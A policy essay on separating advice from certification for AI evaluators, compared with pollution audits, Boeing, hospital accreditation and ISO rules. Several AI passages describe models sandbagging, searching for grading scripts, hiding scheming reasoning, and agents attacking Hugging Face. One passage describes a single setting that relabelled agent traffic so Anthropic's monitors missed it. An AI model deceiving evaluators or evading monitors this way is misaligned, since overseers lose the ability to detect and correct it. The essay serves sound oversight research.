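Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water, recommends improvements, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Safeguards already included a limit of three consecutive years for an audit firm at the same factory, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about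 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for two years at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, auditors under the new system also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

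| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Auditor also gave recommendations | Yes | Yes |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 per cent of factories had smoke particle levels between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range, and 59 per cent over the limit. A reading just inside the limit keeps the client out of trouble without attracting attention. Under the new system, the share of auditors' readings in this range fell to 39 per cent, still well above the engineers' 14 per cent, so the reform didn't end false reporting.

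Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the factories under the new one. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and didn't simply attract more honest firms. These auditors could report honestly when they had a reason to, which is some evidence against a strong version of the psychological argument, that a conflict of interest makes impartial judgement impossible. This evidence is limited, though, because reading a meter leaves less room for unconscious bias than valuing a company, and an auditor who invents a reading without visiting the chimney does so knowingly.

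The factories responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to shut down or cut off from electricity. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

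The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say for certain which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still make up the numbers. Nearly a third of the readings were false when limits on how long an auditor could keep a client were already in force, so those limits alone can't have been enough.

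The Gujarat trial changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked, but auditors made recommendations to factories under both systems. It shows that auditors who give advice can become much more honest when the client no longer chooses or pays them. It doesn't show whether they would have been even more honest without giving advice, because no group of auditors had to stop. The recommendations were also a routine part of the audit, whereas Andersen did $27 million of work for Enron beyond its audit.

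Writers on AI policy sometimes cite the trial as evidence for independence in general. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries to see who should audit advanced AI. It cites the trial to show that an auditor's independence matters, and it also names simultaneous consulting as a conflict of interest. The trial is good evidence on how to choose and pay auditors, but not on whether giving advice makes them more lenient. A government could copy the central fund and the surprise rechecks for AI evaluators whether or not it let them give advice. To test the effect of advice, the government would have to let some evaluators suggest repairs, forbid others to, and have a separate team retest the models each group passed.

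## What does an adviser learn that an outside tester does not?

An adviser who is less willing than an outside tester to report faults can still be the better certifier, but only if the adviser finds many more of them. People usually argue that advisers do find more because they gain tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down.

### The laser that nobody could build from the articles

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the right steers to the right, more or less sharply depending on the lean and the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and memorising it would not teach someone to ride.

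Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, found that some laboratory equipment is like this too. In the early 1970s he interviewed physicists in Britain who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently developed. Collins reported in 1974 that no team had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had personal contact with someone who had built one. Talking to someone who understood the laser but had never made one work wasn't enough, and even contact with a successful builder didn't guarantee success.

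One obstacle was a wire that had to be short. Some physicists made it short because they copied a working machine, without knowing that the length mattered. They couldn't have mentioned it in an article, and a visitor wouldn't have known to ask about it.

Collins later distinguished this kind of knowledge from things people deliberately withhold. A regulator with the power to demand documents can overcome an AI developer's secrecy, but it can't demand a document about something the engineers don't realise they are doing. Somebody has to spend time with them to learn that.

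The physicists in Collins's study who visited a working laser watched, asked questions and went home to build their own. The study is good evidence for putting evaluators next to a developer's engineers. But because the physicists weren't advising the laser's builders, it provides very little evidence about whether evaluators should also suggest repairs.

### What is hard to see from outside

Most outside testers send a model questions and read its answers. If the model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, a safeguard may have blocked it, or the tester may have worded the question badly. It may also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers often have little time to work out which explanation is right. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,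 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

An outside tester can measure a behaviour without knowing what caused it. Suppose a model has started to play along with its training while pursuing another goal. According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), the cause might be one faulty dataset that taught the behaviour directly, or a slight pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks. The dataset would probably be easier to fix. An evaluator would need the training records to tell which was the cause. Apollo expects the developer's own teams to feel pressure to conclude that the problem is easy to fix.

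Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for the grading script during a test and reason about what the grader wants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that remarks about being in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training OpenAI's o3. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. A model may therefore do well partly because it knows it is being tested. An evaluator inside the company can compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use.

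An adviser may also hear worries that never reach a report. Charnock and Williams note that employees may tell an evaluator who works in the building about concerns they haven't raised with their managers. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May 2026, weeks before OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. An outsider who could only test the models would have had no way to learn what the team had noticed.

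Inside access can help a tester find flaws, as METR's three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring systems in early 2026 showed. The monitors covered only traffic that the system labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. METR's tester found that changing a single setting would relabel an agent's traffic, so the monitors would miss it. The monitors also missed work that agents passed on to other agents. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The tester needed that knowledge, but didn't need to have helped design the monitors.

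### Failures that disappear before release

Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model can miss a failure that was visible earlier in training. A scheming model can escape detection if it chooses its moments well and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A half-trained model may not yet meet both conditions. It might write openly about deceiving its trainers halfway through training, then stop writing about it while still intending to deceive them.

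The developer can make this worse without intending to. Its engineers might see alarming reasoning and add examples of nicer-looking reasoning to the training data. Each fix may be sensible, but if they keep doing this until nothing alarming appears, they have in effect trained the model to hide the symptom. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to see intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and a log of what the developer noticed and how it responded.

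Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that developers use new models internally, often long before release. A test just before the public launch comes too late to prevent problems during that period. It also reveals little about the company's monitors and procedures.

Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain. It also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting the argument. The o3 figures still show that something relevant to testing can change a great deal within one training run. In another case, final tests gave false reassurance. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

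### How much difference access makes

An evaluator can make two kinds of mistake about a dangerous ability. A false negative means missing an ability that the model has, and a false positive means overestimating what it can do. Charnock and Tlaie's paper argues that better access should reduce both, and sorts access into three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer explains | When it might be suitable |
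|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send questions and read the answers | Very little | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings | A substantial amount | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | See all of its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive information | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

An evaluator who can see inside a model has more ways to draw out abilities that ordinary questions miss. With more time and background information, the evaluator can also rerun a test that gave an alarming result and discover, for example, that it came from a scoring error.

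The argument is plausible, but it rests on earlier studies and expert discussions, and doesn't show how many mistakes each level of access would prevent. The closest measurement is for automated monitors. METR found that letting them read an AI agent's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52 to 80 per cent, a result cited in Charnock and Williams's paper. Human evaluators might gain more or less, but the result suggests that access alone could bring as large an improvement as advocates of advising hope for.

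### Can an evaluator get the knowledge without advising?

None of these levels requires an evaluator to recommend anything. Embedded evaluators can test live systems, interview staff, attend meetings and read incident logs, which covers most of what is hard to see from outside. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, which also requires a lot of access but no advice. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, asks developers to embed evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with them. That would rule out a large consulting contract, but not unpaid suggestions.

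Governments can also get access by law. Under a draft EU regulation from March 2026, the European Commission could demand every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. It wouldn't have to offer the developer any help in return.

Advising might reveal constraints that nobody had thought to write down. For example, an evaluator might propose a second filter and learn from the engineers that it would make the chatbot too slow. The evaluator could probably have learned this by asking which alternatives the engineers had rejected, but only if it knew enough to ask, and people often don't, as Collins's short wire illustrates. Someone who has to make a repair work may also notice problems that an observer would miss, although an evaluator could get some of this experience by building practice safeguards of its own.

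A developer might also give more access to an adviser that saves it money, for instance by spotting a broken training task a few days early. Apollo is sceptical of this argument, even though it would help Apollo sell its services. Developers already look hard for faults that make their models less useful, and they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Outsiders are most needed for faults that the developer has little commercial reason to look for, such as a well-hidden tendency to scheme. An evaluator that tried to be useful to developers might spend its time on faults they would look for anyway.

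Some knowledge comes from working with several developers. Apollo notes that an outside group can specialise in studying scheming and spread that work across companies. Such a group might recognise a fault in one model because it had seen the same fault in another, as a surveyor who knew the Erika's sister ships might have recognised hers. This knowledge doesn't depend on giving advice either, but developers worry that evaluators will also carry their trade secrets to rivals.

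Long contact with a developer can make an evaluator too trusting. Charnock and Williams suggest having colleagues who work outside the developer periodically review the evaluator's findings. These reviewers would have less tacit knowledge than the embedded team, but they wouldn't share an office with the people whose work they were judging.

### What Boeing's representatives knew

Knowing a system well is not enough to qualify someone to certify it. If it were, the best certifiers would be the developer's own engineers, who know it best. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems, and outside assessors with independence, specialised expertise and a fresh view.

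The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draws on inside knowledge by authorising some employees of aircraft makers to do certification work on its behalf. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA stayed on the company's payroll and knew its aircraft much better than most government engineers could.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. A 2020 report by the US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing hadn't sent certification documents describing this change to the FAA. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. MCAS contributed to two crashes,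 in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the outcome catastrophic. In an investigation also published in 2020, a US House committee found that several of Boeing's representatives knew of this result, but it found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported feeling undue pressure.

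The case shows that people can know about a danger, have a duty to the regulator, and still not report it. It can't show what advice does to a certifier, because these representatives were employees and had a much stronger reason to stay quiet than an outside adviser would. Some of the failure also happened within the FAA, where no one was protecting a client. An embedded AI evaluator could have the same problem if the staff who understood a safeguard were not the ones who wrote the verdict.

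An outside evaluator has milder reasons to hold back, and METR has been unusually frank about them. In July and August 2026, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the company's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that the investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These worries affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and OpenAI did provide more data when asked. Readers still can't tell what the report would have said if METR had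 been legally entitled to return.

### Why people confide in someone who can't punish them

A client may withhold information from someone who can refuse it a certificate. An engineer who thinks a filter is weak may ask a coach for help, but has good reason to keep quiet in front of someone who could delay the launch. Charnock and Williams warn that employees may censor themselves around embedded evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see.

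The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) deals with this by separating advice from enforcement. It funds state agencies and universities to give free consultations to small and medium-sized businesses. A consultant who finds an unguarded saw can't fine the owner and generally doesn't tell OSHA's inspectors about the visit. In return, the owner must agree to fix any serious hazard by a deadline. If the owner refuses, the consultant refers the case to the inspectors.

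The separation isn't complete, because a business that does especially well in the consultation programme can earn a temporary exemption from OSHA's routine inspections. The advisers' opinion can then work rather like a certificate, which gives the business a reason to impress them as well as learn from them.

Aviation has a similar scheme for reporting mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding, but their company had warned only its own pilots. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year.

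NASA removes the names from the reports before sharing what it learns. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes, and a pilot who reports promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. NASA has received more than two million reports even though the FAA pays for the system, so in this case what mattered to pilots was who would see their names.

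Both schemes create a problem for anyone who wants one body to coach and certify. People have a reason to tell the coach less if the certifier will hear it, but if the coach keeps it private, the certifier gains nothing from the coaching. OSHA compromises by letting consultants report serious hazards that the owner won't fix. An AI coach could similarly promise to keep an engineer's worries private unless the developer left a serious fault unrepaired, but then the certifier would learn mainly about the faults the developer didn't fix.

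### The case for inspectors who advise first

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite defend a different approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. An inspector starts at the base with persuasion and advice, and most cases should end there. If the company doesn't cooperate, the inspector moves up to a warning, then to fines and perhaps prosecution, and at the top can suspend or revoke its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the inspector moves back down.

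On this view, advice works better when the adviser also has enforcement power. A manager listens more carefully to a friendly suggestion from an inspector who could close the factory. Companies that want to do the right thing get help instead of an insulting fine, and the regulator saves its resources for those that don't. Starting with punishment can turn a cooperative company into one that hides things and argues about every rule.

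Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found some support for this in a 1994 study of Australian nursing homes, which compared homes' compliance with government standards at two inspections about two years apart. Compliance improved where inspectors expressed clear disapproval of failings but treated the managers with respect. It fell where inspectors either stigmatised the managers or were merely tolerant.

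OSHA's consultants and Ayres and Braithwaite's inspectors may both be right, because they have different goals. A separate adviser is more likely to hear about a hidden fault, while an inspector with power is more likely to get a known fault fixed. For AI, the inspector's advantage depends on having some way to escalate. METR currently has only the bottom layer of the enforcement pyramid, which is persuasion, and a little of the layer above it.

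Ayres and Braithwaite also recognise that a cooperative inspector may become too close to the company. They propose giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiations. An AI evaluator could similarly show its recommendations and the developer's responses to another evaluator, though developers would worry about more people seeing their secrets.

The argument is also mainly about getting companies to obey rules. A nursing-home inspector who recommends handrails can come back and check that they were installed. But if an evaluator recommends a filter against biological weapons, checking that the developer installed it doesn't show that it works.

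### Teaching a developer to pass the test

A coach who knows what the test contains can help a developer pass it without making the model much safer. Suppose there are 100 ways to get round the chatbot's filter. In March the evaluator tries 20 of them, all of which work, and gives the transcripts to the engineers, who train the filter on those 20. In June the evaluator repeats the same 20 attacks and none works, but the other 80 still do. The measured failure rate has fallen from 100 per cent to zero, while the true rate is still 80 per cent.

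These numbers are invented. A good repair would also stop many related attacks, but the June test can't distinguish it from a narrow one because the test uses only attacks the engineers have already seen. This can happen without anyone cheating, since the engineers fixed what the evaluator showed them and the evaluator checked those fixes.

Ship surveyors have less of this problem. A classification society can publish its rule that a plate must be 16 millimetres thick, because a shipyard can pass only by using steel that thick. A test of an AI model usually covers a small sample of what people might ask it, so the model can learn to do well on that sample without doing well on other requests.

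Evaluators therefore have secrets to protect too. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that outside testing needs privacy on both sides, partly so that evaluators can keep some tests hidden from developers. The draft EU regulation would let the Commission order a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's tests. With logging on, a developer could read the questions as they arrived and adapt the model before the next round.

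If evaluators come every three months, a developer can tidy its records and prepare its staff before each visit. Charnock and Williams suggest unannounced checks, though these are hard to arrange when visitors need security vetting and company laptops. They also recommend a continuous presence where possible.

An evaluator that both coaches and certifies could hold back half of its attacks for the final test, which would catch a filter that had merely memorised the examples. Holding them back wouldn't help much if the same people, with the same habits, wrote both halves, because advice based on the first half would also prepare the filter for the second. The more of its thinking the evaluator shares with the engineers, the more useful its coaching will be, and the less its own test in June can reveal. The regulator would do better to use attacks for that test from people who had no part in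 the coaching.

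## How do other industries keep advice and certification apart?

Some regulators in other industries require advice and certification to come from separate companies. Others let one firm do both, provided it does them for different clients or with different staff.

### Certifiers that may not advise at all

One of the strictest rules covers companies that certify management systems. The ban on consultancy that European Accreditation quotes comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It bars certifiers, and any business they control, from giving management-system advice to anyone, including companies they will never certify. A sister company may still give advice, but the standard treats that as a significant threat to impartiality. The recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the advice ends before certifying that client. The same wait applies to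 staff who have advised a client and want to audit it.

Europe's rules for medical devices go further in one respect by also restricting sister companies. Before a pacemaker goes on sale in the European Union, a notified body, usually a private company approved by a national authority, has to assess it. Under a 2017 regulation, a notified body can't advise the manufacturer, its suppliers or its commercial competitors on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of devices under assessment. It also can't have links to an organisation that gives such advice. Assessors who used to work for a manufacturer, or who advised it on devices, must stay off its assessments for three years. The regulation probably mentions competitors because a notified body that had helped design a rival's pacemaker might judge this one too harshly.

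The general standard for product certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065, is less strict. It forbids consultancy only for the certifier's own clients, and defines consultancy as taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the product. A separate company in the same group may do this work if its staff take no part in reviewing the product or deciding on the certificate. People who have advised on a product must wait before judging it, for a period the certifier can set, commonly two years.

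### Advising one client and certifying another

The US defence department lets firms sell both advice and assessments, but not to the same customer. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires many contractors to have an outside assessor check how they protect sensitive information. Anyone who helped a contractor prepare can't take part in assessing that contractor for the next three years. A CMMC certificate also lasts three years, so a firm that has just advised a contractor will usually miss one assessment and may be eligible for the next.

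That timing would work very differently for an AI model. The evaluator that suggested a second filter in March could not judge it in June or in the following two and a half years. By then, the developer would probably have replaced both the filter and the model.

American rules for credit rating agencies focus on the advice itself. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities often discussed a deal with a rating agency while they were still putting it together. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission amended its rule 17g-5 to forbid an agency from rating a security if the agency, or anyone associated with it, had made recommendations about the issuer's structure, assets, liabilities or activities. The ban has no time limit, but the agency can still rate the bank's other securities.

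A credit rating agency may still tell a bank how a proposed deal scores under the agency's model. The bank can then change the deal and ask again until it gets the rating it wants, without the agency recommending anything.

Rule 17g-5 also bars an agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that provided 10 per cent or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. For packaged securities, the agency must get the bank's promise to give rival agencies the same information, so that they can publish their own ratings without being hired.

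Inspection bodies can choose a grade of independence. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 has three types:

| Type | Relation to the thing inspected | Whom it may serve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Neither the body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain it | Anyone |
| B | A separate unit of an organisation that does some of these things | Only its own organisation |
| C | Part of an organisation that does some of these things, with the duties kept apart | Anyone |

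In a Type C body, the person who designed an item generally can't inspect it, but a colleague can. Buyers can at least see from the label which arrangement applies. CMMC assessors must meet this standard as well as the department's own rule on advice.

### Explaining a requirement or solving the problem

All these rules let certifiers explain what a requirement means. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets out the limits in the most detail. An auditor may explain the purpose of a requirement, share general good practice and point out where a client could improve. Certifiers can also run training courses if they keep to generic information. But an auditor who finds a fault must not suggest its cause or its solution.

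These invented sentences show roughly where each rule draws the line:

| Rule | The certifier may say | The certifier may not say |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | "Nobody has reviewed these complaints, and the standard requires a review." | "Have your quality manager review them every Monday, using this form." |
| EU medical devices | "Your file must show that the coating is safe in contact with blood." | "Use this other coating instead." |
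| ISO/IEC 17065 | "The casing reached 95 degrees, and the limit is 85." | "We'll redesign the casing with two more vents." |
| CMMC | "This requirement covers remote logins too." | "We'll set up your logins now and assess them next year." |
| Rule 17g-5 | "Under our model, this deal doesn't get the top rating." | "Take out the riskiest mortgages and it will." |
| ISO/IEC 17020, Type A | "This weld is cracked." | "We'll repair the weld and then inspect it." |

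The sentences on the right differ widely in how much involvement they allow. An auditor breaks the management-system rule by making one specific suggestion, but a product certifier breaks the product rule only by taking part in the design or another stage of the product's life. Someone who tells an engineer "two more vents might help" is in a grey area, as is the ship surveyor who suggests moving a frame.

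If the line between advice and certification is too vague, it can also stop certifiers from giving useful explanations. In 2022 the EU's coordination group for medical devices had to tell notified bodies that structured discussions with manufacturers, before and during an assessment, did not count as consultancy.

### Dividing a firm from within

The loosest arrangement keeps advice and certification in one institution but separates the people, pay or information. In 2020 Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, asked the four largest accounting firms to separate their audit practices from the rest of their business by June 2024. Each audit practice has its own mostly independent board and produces its own accounts. The audit partners' pay must reflect the profits and quality of their audit work, and the practice should not depend on a lasting subsidy from the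 consultants.

Operational separation restricts who gives advice and how the firm rewards them, but not what they can say. An auditor should report only that a company's stock records don't match what is in the warehouse, while a consultant in another part of the firm might recommend a system for keeping those records. Other British rules limit what the firm may sell to the companies it audits, as Sarbanes-Oxley does in America.

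It is hard to tell how much the separation has improved audits. All four firms made the change over the same few years, so there is no similar group of undivided firms to compare them with. During those years the FRC was also inspecting their work and fining them for bad audits, which could also have improved audits.

EY, one of the four, tried to go much further and split its audit and consulting businesses into separate companies worldwide. It gave up in April 2023, after its American partners disagreed about how much of the tax practice should stay with the auditors. Auditors need tax specialists to check a company's accounts, so a complete split would have forced EY to divide its specialists or have the auditors hire new ones. This is a real drawback of separation, although the auditors could have used the specialists' expertise without having them advise the same client.

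### The Joint Commission and its consultants

The Joint Commission, an American non-profit that inspects and accredits hospitals, has separated its advisers from its inspectors since 1987. Its accreditation generally counts as proof that a hospital meets the federal conditions for payment by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. More than 80 per cent of hospitals relied on this accreditation in 2003, according to *Hospital Accreditation* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress.

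In 1986 the Joint Commission created a consulting affiliate, now called Joint Commission Resources (JCR), to help hospitals meet its standards. By 2005 the Joint Commission accredited 4,365 hospitals, and JCR had 903 hospital clients.

The two organisations call the rules that separate them a firewall. JCR's consultants work in separate offices with their own telephones and computers. They can't tell the inspectors which hospitals are clients, and the inspectors can't ask. If inspectors arrive at a hospital while a JCR consultant is there, the consultant must leave immediately. Nobody may inspect a hospital they have advised in the past three years. JCR also can't help a hospital challenge an accreditation decision or fix faults that inspectors found.

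Many of these rules were only a few years old when GAO investigated. Until January 2004, some inspectors also worked as JCR consultants.

Congress asked for the investigation because of the financial ties between the Joint Commission and its affiliate, JCR. In May 2006 the Senate Finance Committee (2006) released a letter questioning whether the Joint Commission could accredit hospitals independently while JCR profited from helping them pass. GAO found that the Joint Commission appointed JCR's directors and chief executive, could dismiss them, and approved JCR's budget and strategy. JCR gave the Joint Commission $3.2 million in surplus funds in 2004. In the first nine months of 2005 it paid the Joint Commission about $700,000 in royalties and $2.6 million for services such as accounting and legal work.

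An inspector who doesn't know which hospitals buy advice has little reason to favour them. But the Joint Commission's leaders, who set the accreditation standards and ran the inspections, knew that consulting brought in money. The firewall between consulting and inspection therefore did more to limit individual inspectors' conflicts of interest than the institution's.

GAO found little sign that staff were breaking the rules, but the checks were weak. The firewall policy required annual audits in 2004 and 2005, but nobody carried them out. The Joint Commission said its legal department wasn't equipped to do them. An outside firm reviewed the firewall in 2005 and found only minor breaches, such as a shared computer folder that JCR's publishing and education staff could open. The firm considered the safeguards a reasonable effort but would not certify that they protected the integrity of accreditation,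 because there was no standard for judging that.

GAO also interviewed 25 staff members, and none knew of anyone suggesting that a hospital would do better if it hired JCR. A confidential hotline received three calls in its first ten months, none about a breach of the firewall. This is mildly reassuring, but GAO warned that its interviews didn't represent all staff, and anyone who had broken the rules had good reason not to mention it.

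Representative Pete Stark, one of the members of Congress who requested the report, thought it confirmed his concerns. Credentialing Resource Center's *Stark* quotes a statement on his behalf that the Joint Commission's control over JCR provided "numerous opportunities for conflicts of interest". But GAO had not shown that anyone took those opportunities. It studied how the two organisations shared control, money and information, but didn't test whether JCR's clients had easier inspections.

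There was already evidence that the Joint Commission's inspections missed a lot. In 2004 GAO had reported on 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors checked again. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems in 123 of those. GAO's figures don't show whether missed problems were more common among hospitals that bought advice, so we can't tell from them whether consulting was to blame.

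The drawback of the firewall, as with confidential coaching generally, is that inspectors don't learn about problems the consultants find. For example, a JCR consultant who learns that nurses on one ward often skip a safety check can't tell the inspectors. The Joint Commission can still use general lessons from consulting to improve its standards.

### Why the government decided a firewall wasn't enough

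In 2006 the government couldn't withdraw the Joint Commission's authority, because Congress had written it into law. Congress ended that special status in 2008, and since 2010 the Joint Commission, like other accreditors, has had to apply for approval from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

CMS has since decided to restrict the advice itself. Starting in June 2027, its regulation *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) will bar an accreditor from selling consulting to a hospital before its first inspection of that hospital, in the 12 months before the next scheduled inspection, or in response to a complaint it has received about the hospital.

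Suppose the Joint Commission inspects a hospital in June 2028 and must return by June 2031. JCR can sell the hospital advice until June 2030 and must then stop for a year. But inspections must be unannounced and hard to predict, so inspectors might arrive in December 2030, only six months after JCR's last visit. The hospital can still hire an unrelated consultant, or another accreditor, at any time.

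CMS worried that an accreditor might overlook a client's faults to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate the faults of hospitals that hadn't bought advice, to persuade them to buy some. A firewall can keep an inspector from knowing who the clients are, but CMS argued that the conflict of interest could affect the accreditation decision even if it didn't affect the details of the inspection.

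Some accreditors and hospitals objected that their firewalls already worked. One respondent pointed out that the new rule would weaken the firewall, because consultants would now need to know when each client's next inspection was due. CMS agreed that they would need to know this. Another respondent argued that inspections might improve if inspectors knew about a hospital's earlier faults and could check that it had fixed them properly. CMS replied only that firewalls were not sufficient, which doesn't answer that argument.

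The final rule restricts only fee-based consulting, which it defines as reviewing one facility through a simulated inspection, with a written report and help to correct the faults before the real one. An accreditor could therefore tell a class open to all hospitals, "Our standard requires you to track infections." During the banned year, it could not charge one hospital for a trial inspection and then report, "Your infection records have gaps on two wards, and here is how to fix them." It could do the same for free, because the rule exempts advice given without a fee.

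That exemption makes sense if money is the only worry, but free advice can also create the self-review threat. A similar rule for AI would not cover METR's unpaid recommendations.

The regulation also makes some of the Joint Commission's practices compulsory for every accreditor that sells advice to hospitals it accredits. The consultants must work in a separate division or company with separate staff, and inspectors can't promote the consulting service. The accreditor's owners and employees must stay out of a hospital's accreditation if they have a recent interest in that hospital through their own work or a close relative's. If an accreditor breaks the limits on consulting, CMS can put it under review or withdraw its approval.

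### Do the safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The hospital case provides decent evidence that an institution can keep client names from its inspectors, but almost no evidence on whether doing so makes inspections stricter. CMS wrote that it had seen no evidence that larger facilities that buy advice consistently do better in inspections than smaller ones that don't. Buying advice may not make inspectors more lenient, and it may not improve hospitals much. Facilities that buy advice may also have had more problems before they bought it.

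From 2027 it should be easier to find out, because accreditors will have to tell CMS, on request and when they apply for approval, which facilities bought advice and when. Researchers could compare these records with the results of independent inspections, but CMS has no plans to publish the records. CMS's new way of checking accreditors is to send government inspectors to watch their teams at work, and a team that knows it is being watched will probably be more careful than usual. Repeating the auditors' measurements later, as engineers did in Gujarat, is a better test.

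Separating advice from accreditation should cost American hospitals little. Five of the nine accreditors that CMS has approved for Medicare sell no advice, so an accreditor can evidently stay in business without it. Hospitals also have plenty of other consultants. CMS expects the regulation as a whole to impose trivial costs. Some hospitals would still have to pay a new consultant to learn what the old one knew, and respondents complained that outsiders lack an accreditor's experience of real inspections.

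A shortage of certifiers has delayed medical device approvals in Europe. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and the certifiers, called notified bodies, had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Assessments often took more than a year. Hospitals risked losing devices they already used, so in 2023 the EU postponed the compliance deadlines from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

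The ban on consultancy probably caused little of this delay. The regulation required manufacturers to have older devices reassessed under tougher rules, and notified bodies had to be approved again before they could start. The previous rules had already barred notified bodies from designing the devices they assessed. But strict separation did make the shortage harder to relieve, because a notified body couldn't hire a manufacturer's former engineer and immediately assign them to that manufacturer's files.

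Keeping certifiers out of design did not prevent Europe's best-known medical device scandal either. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. Unannounced visits and tests of the implants would have been more useful than another rule restricting certifiers' advice.

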